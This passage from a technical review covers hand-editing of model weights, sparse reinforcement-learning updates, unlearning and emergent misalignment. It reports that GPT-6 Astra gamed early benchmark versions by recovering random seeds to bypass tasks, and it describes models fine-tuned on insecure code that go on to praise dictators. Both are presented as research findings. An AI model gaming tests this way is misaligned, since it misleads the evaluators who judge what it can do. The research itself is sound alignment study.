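In one of the repair tasks that can be solved from the weights alone, the experimenters overwrote several units of a network whose output stays the same when certain inputs change places. Because of this symmetry, healthy units must come in matching groups. For example, if three inputs can appear in any order and one unit weights them 1, 2 and 4, five more units must cover the other orders. If one of the six is missing and a stray unit fits no group, the editor can tell which unit to replace and what to write in its place. Astra passed all 34 instances of this kind without running a network. In one of them, the experimenters had overwritten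 8 of 36 units, and Astra's repair matched the original exactly on all 2,048 test inputs.

Other repairs depended on real data. In one set, a network had learned to recognise 12 breeds of cat and dog. The experimenters then trained its last two layers further on mislabelled photographs. In each of two groups of similar-looking breeds, they labelled three breeds as a fourth. Astra received the damaged weights, the list of wrong labels and a full description of the training, but no photographs. To pass, the repaired network had to come within 8 percentage points of the undamaged network's accuracy.

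Astra passed 5 of 10 instances after half a round of the faulty training and 1 of 10 after eight rounds. It could work out which direction to move the weights, but the right distance depends on how strongly real photographs activate the units. Astra estimated that distance from statistics of the weights and usually made the correction too small. After eight rounds, the six breeds that had lost their names were still 29.9 points below their healthy accuracy on average.

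Missing photographs do not fully explain these failures. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if some permitted method had solved the same instance, so all 54 failed repairs in the table could have succeeded. Astra submitted its repaired breed classifiers without running them. Three programs it had written for instances it had passed could together repair 8 of the 10 networks with four rounds of damage, although Astra had repaired only one of those.

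Weights can also hold more information about the training data than one might expect. In another task, Astra had to adapt a breed classifier to photographs with some of the colour values missing. The network's first layer had 96 filters, each of which took a weighted sum of the 12 colour values in a small block, and the network stored the variance of each sum over the training photographs. If $a_k$ are the weights of filter $k$, the stored variance is

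$$\sigma_k^2 = a_k^\top C\, a_k$$

where $C$ contains the variances and covariances of the colour values. $C$ has 78 unknown entries, so the 96 equations were enough to find them all. Astra used the result to estimate the missing colours and passed 49 of 50 instances without seeing a photograph.

A better editor can do more with the same information. GPT-6 Astra passed one of 15 instances graded on photographs, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the only one of eight models to repair the classifiers trained on wrong names. The comparison between the two Astra models favours the newer one, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose instances on which the older one had done worst and did not run it again.

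Judging someone else's repair from the weights was harder still. GPT-6 Astra had to say which of ten proposed repairs brought a breed classifier within 8 points of its healthy accuracy. When the proposals were at least 6 points from that limit, 85% of its verdicts were right. When the margin was 3 points, 54% were right, slightly fewer than if it had rejected every repair. It did better when asked only whether an edit would raise or lower the recognition of one breed, passing all 30 scored instances. A model may be able to tell the direction of an edit's effect from the weights but not its size, so developers have to test a repair on real inputs.

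### Requests that cannot be met

An editor also needs to recognise when a small edit cannot do what the developer wants. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes five tasks that mix two kinds of request. In one kind, the model has a skill but something blocks it, as in the looping Qwen model. In the other, the model never learned the skill or knowledge, and the editor should refuse to make the edit.

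Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on these tasks, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.18. These two lowest scores may be unfair, because a run scored zero if an automatic check suspected a breach of the rules, and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. The editors were judging mainly from the weights, not from how the unchanged model answered a range of prompts. Marasini and colleagues assumed that no small edit could supply missing knowledge, so these results are not evidence for that claim.

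On the repair tasks that targeted language models, no editor came close to matching a fix found by gradient training. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored above zero on any of the four looping tasks. However, for half of the benchmark's 42 tasks, the solution used to prove the task possible relied on information or methods the editors didn't have, such as gradient training. Some of these failures may therefore have the same cause as those on the breed classifiers.

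### How planted faults differ from real ones

The main faults that Bolla and colleagues introduced suit their repair tools unusually well, because each fault adds a single direction to a few columns and projection removes a single direction. They also damaged four models in more ordinary ways, by fine-tuning them on unrelated text, with too large a step size, or on wrong labels. A script that tried several repairs changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points. LoRA training on correct examples raised it from 34.9% to 74.6%, from 60.2% to 76.8%, and from 50.8% to 71.9%. Faulty training probably spreads its changes over many weights and directions, so there is no single component to remove.

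Projection also did little for undamaged models. Out of 96 prompts, Qwen2.5 went from 45 correct answers to 46 or 47, SmolLM2 from 29 to 28 or 29, and Pythia from 10 to between 5 and 8. It restored these models almost completely when they had a planted obstacle. This fits the optimisation explanation, although a tool made for one kind of fault might miss other improvements.

Artificial damage can leave clues that real faults would not. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) compares a damaged row of weights to a photograph saved twice as a JPEG. If someone rescales the row and rounds it again, some values never occur and others occur too often, which can reveal the rescaling. In early versions of WEBench, GPT-6 Astra worked out the random seed behind some networks' starting weights in 15 instances and used it to bypass the task. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded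 those results and rebuilt the tasks. *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) uses more realistic faults that arise when developers convert or deploy a model, but these also have a known inverse.

Most of the networks are also far smaller than deployed language models. The largest in *Bench the Weights* has 230 million weights, and the trained networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000. WeightBench includes models with up to 7 billion weights, but its repair scores are low.

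The repairers in *Bench the Weights* also had the advantage of knowing what score to aim for. If an agent has restored 10% of a network's performance and can see that another network of the same design does much better, it has good reason to keep looking. A developer who wants to improve a deployed model has no such target, and cannot tell whether an edit that leaves the score unchanged is useless or the first half of a repair.

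## Small weight changes found by training

Even when a search for a better edit fails, better weights may exist close to the current ones. Gradient training can check this. If it finds a very small change that makes a model much better, then shared weights do not rule out such improvements, and the main obstacle for hand-made edits is finding them. Training has found such changes, mostly through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but most of the improvement seems to come from abilities the models already had.

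### Low-rank adaptation and checkable rewards

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to keep a trained change small. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the developer trains $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example dimension for $W$ and 8 as an example value of $r$. A square matrix of that size has about 16.8 million weights, and LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At $r = 1$ the change is a rank-one edit, like ROME's. Although LoRA trains few numbers, the product $BA$ normally changes every weight in the matrix.

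In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question and a program marks each one right or wrong, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. GRPO, a common version, multiplies the update for answer $i$ by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

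where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none differs from the mean and the question teaches the model nothing. Standard GRPO therefore learns only from questions that the model already answers correctly some of the time.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few numbers this kind of training needs. Even at $r = 1$, LoRA trains about 2.5 million numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, has no such minimum:

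$$W' = W + v_1 M_1 + v_2 M_2 + \cdots + v_u M_u$$

Each $M_i$ is a fixed random combination of the original matrix's strongest directions (two in the main experiments). Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which many weight matrices can share.

Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. However, the paper reporting these results quotes an earlier measurement of 88.2% for the unmodified model. The model can evidently score much higher than 76% under other test settings, so most of the 15-point gain probably came from ability it already had.

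The gains were larger on harder tests. These are the results after training on difficult mathematics problems:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

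Training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87% of it. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers hold 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is far too little to hold a method for solving competition problems, and nobody chose the random combinations to suit mathematics, so most of the ability must already be in the rest of the network. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer answers.

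Differences between models support this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to nearly match full training. Among models with about 3 billion weights, training 100 numbers brought Qwen to 74% on GSM8K but Llama to only 60%. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case it had more existing ability for the small change to bring out.

The kind of feedback also mattered. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate written solutions, it reached 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. They think this is because a written solution contains many details unrelated to its correctness, such as its exact wording. A model that imitates the solution has to learn those details too, whereas a reward only indicates whether the answer was right.

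Training more parameters does not always help. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that LoRA with GRPO performed about equally well across low values of $r$ but collapsed abruptly at high ones. Neither larger batches nor more answers per question prevented the collapse.

### Updates that leave most weights unchanged

Reinforcement learning can also leave most weights unchanged, even when it is free to change all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training. Between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were the same after more than 8,000 training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on written examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

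These updates are less local than they look from the percentages. In one 7-billion-weight model, training changed 23% of the weights, or about 1.6 billion, while Astra changed only 131,072 to stop Qwen from looping. The changes were spread across nearly every layer and matrix, and almost none of them had low rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that full training had changed. This model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after full training, and its weights ended up almost the same as the fully trained model's. Training the other weights was therefore unnecessary for the gain. But the researchers knew which weights to train only because they had already completed a full run.

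Part of the sparsity comes from rounding to the 16-bit format bf16, which also erased parts of some unlearning edits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights did not change. A typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight near 0.0123 needs about ten steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. They also cite a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

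*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes more visible an existing tendency of training to change some weights rather than others. In its experiments, reinforcement learning changed the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest directions less often than chance would predict. Avoiding those directions could limit side effects if many functions depend on them. TinyLoRA, however, improves performance while working entirely within them, so avoiding them isn't necessary for a gain.

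The optimiser also has a large effect on how many weights change. AdamW, the standard choice, adjusts the step size for each weight, so even weights with small gradients move. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with plain gradient descent. On Qwen3-8B, the share of changed weights fell from 8.7% to less than 0.02%, about the same as in Astra's edit. The average score on six mathematics and science tests was 70.0%, compared with 69.5% for AdamW. Changing far fewer weights can therefore work as well as the usual update, but these scores don't show how much either method improved the original model.

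Many different small updates to the same model may work well. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from different reinforcement-learning runs point in largely unrelated directions, so two runs could change many of the same weights in different ways. The existence of many good updates would fit the experiments in which randomly chosen attention heads or weights worked as well as selected ones.

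### Whether the training adds ability

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds ability or releases it, researchers let the original model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has ten problems. A model solves eight of them with probability 0.1 each on each attempt and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 is 8%, and its pass@100 is 80% because $1 - 0.9^{100}$ is almost 1. If training raises the probability on the eight problems to 0.6, pass@1 rises to 48% but pass@100 stays at 80%. The model has become much more reliable without solving any new problems. If training also makes it unable to solve one of the eight, pass@1 still rises to 42%, but pass@100 falls to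 70%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection, Omni-MATH, as well as on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
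|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

A similar trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition over many attempts. The original model solved those 19 and four more.

Lucky guesses could inflate such figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had correctly answered 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and they are harder to pass by guessing because the code has to satisfy a set of tests.

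The original model often needs only a few attempts to solve a problem that the trained model gets right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after training. When the original model sampled its answers, it solved these problems 23.5% of the time on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, but that better answer formatting had a much larger effect.

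The main objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that a fall in pass@256 can hide new successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training usually samples only eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is already almost 1. Further training on the problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model tries, which can make other problems unsolvable.

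They tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before. They then designed a training method that mostly ignores problems the model can already solve. This method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On three other tests, the new method's pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 points above the original model's.

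The AIME gain amounts to three problems out of 30. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If $p$ is 1 in 500, the model will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Training that raises $p$ to 1 in 50 would make success within 256 attempts almost certain, and the problem would count as newly solvable. When all eight sampled answers are wrong, Chen and colleagues' method can only make those answers less probable. It receives no information about the right answer, so any success has to come from alternatives to which the model already gave some probability.

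Other researchers have trained for longer. ProRL, a project from 2025, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from its 1.5-billion-weight model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. They raised the number of answers per question from 16 to 512:

| Model | Answers sampled in further training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles and similar tasks |
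|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3,000 steps | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Continued with 16 answers per question | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| Continued with 512 answers per question | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The model kept improving with larger samples, but 20 million answers raised its score by only 1.3 to 2.2 points. The optimisation explanation would predict this once training has directly rewarded a target for thousands of steps. Liu and colleagues measured pass@1, so we cannot tell from the results whether the extra successes were on problems that the original model could never solve.

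*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, could reconcile the two sides. In its experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. Standard mathematics and programming tests don't meet the first condition because pretraining covers those subjects heavily, so new abilities are more likely to appear on unfamiliar tasks.

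Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@100 is about 9%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time and its pass@100 is almost 100%. The model could already do every step before training, but nobody would have said it could solve the problem. With a large enough $k$, even random text would eventually contain the answer, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge.

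The evidence suggests that most of the improvement on ordinary mathematics tests comes from releasing abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning probably does add new capabilities, but these gains are smaller and need long training or well-chosen tasks. The smallest updates are best classed as releasing existing abilities until someone tests them differently, because Morris and colleagues studied only mathematics and did not compare the models over many attempts.

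The evidence that training can add ability is clearer when the training data supply that ability. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model beat the model it started from at every value of $k$. This result is consistent with the argument that a new skill requires information from outside the network, but the training did not limit how much the weights could change.

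### The feedback behind a small update

Finding a small update can take far more information than the update contains. In the GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues had their model answer each of 7,500 problems four times per pass over three passes, producing 90,000 marked answers. Each mark carries at most one bit, so the training used up to 90,000 bits of feedback to set 13 numbers that hold 208 bits in total. The team repeated the training with seven step sizes to find the best one.

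Copying a known improvement takes much less compute, though a model with that improvement must be trained first. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for LoRA additions trained to imitate models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Each addition had only 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model it was added to. Training on 100 randomly chosen problems was enough to match the imitated model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for all four pairs of models tested. The imitated model supplies a probability for every possible next token, which gives much more information than a single score per answer.

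Partial knowledge of how the trained model works is a poor substitute for this feedback. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified a small set of internal features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Switching them off greatly reduced the trained model's accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small fraction of the gain from training.

Hand-made edits start with much less information than gradient training has. Even if an editor were given TinyLoRA's 13 adjustable numbers and allowed only two values for each, there would be 8,192 combinations to try. Astra had 50 forward passes to find and test its edit to Qwen. Gradient training doesn't have to try combinations one by one, because it uses each marked answer to work out which way to move all 13 numbers at once.

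## Experiments that vary entanglement or the timing of the correction

Much of the evidence on entanglement so far comes from comparing facts, methods or models that differ in several ways. More direct experiments vary how much a model's functions overlap, or when the developer makes the correction, and keep everything else as fixed as possible. In these experiments, removal does less damage when training has kept the target separate from the model's other functions, and changes made during training usually hold better than later ones.

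### Unlearning in six models with different entanglement

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models on English Wikipedia and varied how far each one separated biology from other subjects. Each model had 254 million weights and was trained on the same 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed a separate group of neighbouring subjects, and the remaining articles were the retain set.

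To control the separation, they used selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It refines an idea from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which is to choose where a network learns something by blocking part of the gradient for each piece of data. In each layer, Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. The training program then handled articles in three ways:

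- For a biology article, it ran the whole network but updated only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, it switched the reserved weights off and updated the rest, so the model learned to manage without them.
- For the remaining articles, it trained all the weights as usual.

The six models began with ordinary training and switched to masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps. SGTM normally ends by deleting the reserved weights, but Wybitul and colleagues kept them and applied standard unlearning methods without specifying which weights were reserved.

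To check that the models differed, they ran articles from each group through them and averaged the final layer's activations over each text, so that each text became a point and each group a cloud of points. They measured the separation between clouds in three ways, one of which compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between them. Biology moved away from the other subjects on all three measures as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. The neighbouring subjects also moved away from the retain set, but only a quarter to a third as far.

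They tried three unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) minimises

$$L_R(\theta) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

where $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set, $\theta_0$ are the $n$ original weights and $\lambda$ is a constant. It therefore moves the weights as far as it can from where they started while keeping the retain set predictable. The third method was RMU, which scrambles activations on the forget set.

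Wybitul and colleagues compared the models when unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, so the probability of the correct token had typically fallen by about a third. The table shows how much more damage each method did in the most entangled model than in the most separated ones.

| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
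| WDR | about 1.3 times as much | slightly more |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear difference |

The WGA result is the clearest. For WDR, the differences are within the margin of error, perhaps because its loss contains no biology text and so cannot selectively change the reserved weights. RMU damaged the retain set only about a hundredth as much as WDR did, so a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking was also an exception to the pattern for RMU, doing about as well as the most separated models.

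The experiment rules out differences in data or unlearning method as the cause, but Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may change other properties of a model besides entanglement. One such property may be location, since masking also gathers biology knowledge into a small set of weights, where gradient ascent could find it more easily. They measured damage only immediately after unlearning, so the results don't show whether separation makes removal last.

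*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of location by planting knowledge in known weights, using models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The knowledge concerned 1,200 fictional people picked at random from an existing dataset, each with a phone number, an email address and other details. The study split them into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated every weight.

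Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details well but mostly missed the weights that held them, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues limited a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the details and resisted the same attacks. The removal was clean even though those weights were also trained on ordinary text and so shared with general language. But the experiment was designed to keep the details to forget and the details to keep in different weights, and developers cannot count on that separation in an ordinary model.

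### Preventing a bad disposition or removing it later

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model may therefore be learning what sort of character would write such code, and then playing that character everywhere.

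In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. Because the answer was the same, any difference in the residual stream had to come from the description. For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf found the four directions that captured most of this difference. The directions from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical and random directions would give about 0.0008.

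Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the residual stream at every step of a harmful fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the directions only while an already fine-tuned model was answering, misalignment fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Fine-tuning may have given the behaviour other ways to affect the output, or removal may be weaker at that stage, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

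Prevention also had a large side effect, cutting the model's score on the narrow behaviour in its training data from 0.902 to zero. That behaviour was itself bad advice, and the score came from the same ratings as the misalignment figures, so the drop partly restates the main result. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities or whether it could still portray a bad character in fiction.

A milder intervention suggests that this second ability is at risk. Nadaf barred fine-tuning from changing a set of weight directions that harmful fine-tuning runs had in common. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell slightly, but its score for writing as a capable bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Barring random directions instead gave a score of 9.56. None of Nadaf's interventions substantially reduced misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour, as one would expect if misalignment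 and the narrow behaviour depend on the same internal directions.

Nadaf also tried three weight edits after fine-tuning, and none removed the disposition:

- The first tried to separate a general disposition to behave badly from the ability to portray someone bad. It reduced the ability more than the disposition.
- The second subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the persona directions. That part was only 0.3% of the update, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
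- The third removed the persona directions from the columns that write to the residual stream, much as GPT-6 Astra did with the loop direction. The edited model became misaligned at the same strength of injection as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what came back lay in the space that the edit had cleared.

These failures are weaker evidence about timing than they seem, because all three edits used the same basis, or way of translating activation directions into weight directions. The resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. The fine-tuning updates were concentrated in the other set of directions, from the milder intervention, which Nadaf never edited after training. Blocking weight updates along the persona directions during fine-tuning also barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6%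 with blocking and 26.7% without. The edits may therefore have failed because they targeted the wrong weights, regardless of timing. All the results also come from a single model.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid having to remove dangerous knowledge by never teaching it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A more precise version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

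The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but the same training did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

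A filtered model can still use information from its prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together.

Filtering whole documents also misses dangerous sentences in harmless documents and discards harmless sentences in dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their best model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in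 biology.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore medical knowledge. Undoing the best token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore depends heavily on how much of the relevant text the filter catches.

We can learn little about entanglement from these results, because a model that never learned something has no knowledge of it to separate from the rest. But they suggest that when knowledge returns quickly after unlearning, the cause is usually information left in the weights. If a little fine-tuning were enough to teach any model the subject, the filtered models would have learned it too.

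### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient masking is a better test of whether separation helps, because the model learns the unwanted subject and the developer then deletes it. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia with SGTM, confined biology to the reserved weights and set those weights to zero after training. They then fine-tuned the result on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model:

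| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Masking slowed learning of other subjects by about 5%, so a developer would need that much more computation to reach the same quality.

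SGTM also tolerates mislabelled data well. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved weights had encoded some Spanish from the labelled examples, the unlabelled ones mostly updated those weights too. The share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

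Masking does not always produce a clean separation. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a version that confined repeated passages to certain neurons. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were removed, and removing them harmed its other predictions more the longer it had trained. The rest of the network had probably come to rely on them. SGTM guards against this by switching off its reserved weights for part of the training.

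In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject, and the developer can switch modules on or off for different users. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced five versions of the model, each with different subjects available, using a fifth of the training that five separately filtered models would need.

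GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Switched-off subjects were about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as filtered ones, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after training. When half the labels were missing, GRAM did better than filtering. Its loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. But Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

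Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, separated much smaller pieces of knowledge. They trained a 1-billion-weight model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles so that a developer could remove any one of them. In each layer, 500 neurons were active for every article. Each article also used a fixed random set of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. To remove an article, the developer stops using its set.

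Doing so removed facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to the article after training, damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a second test, Ghosal and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books. Their model relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them, while fine-tuning reversed NPO within 10 steps. Their model averaged 56.0% accuracy on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

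The sinks separate knowledge without giving each article its own weights. With 6 million articles each using 100 of 8,000 sinks, on average a sink serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only one or two sinks. As with features in superposition, the separation depends on how much the combinations overlap.

The developer still has to decide before training what counts as a removable source, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test requests that cut across those divisions. In their main tests, they switched off an article's sinks without deleting them, so anyone with the weights could switch them back on. Removing the article permanently requires setting those sinks to zero, which also removes a little of what the model stored from every other article that uses them.

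### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained a model in the ordinary way can still get some of these benefits, but doing so takes substantial compute. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether giving the right outputs is enough for lasting removal.

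Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, and a teacher of the same size on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to match the teacher. Both matched it almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English. When both students and the teacher were then fine-tuned on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the other student took about as long as the teacher. The same happened when they replaced Korean with multiplication and division.

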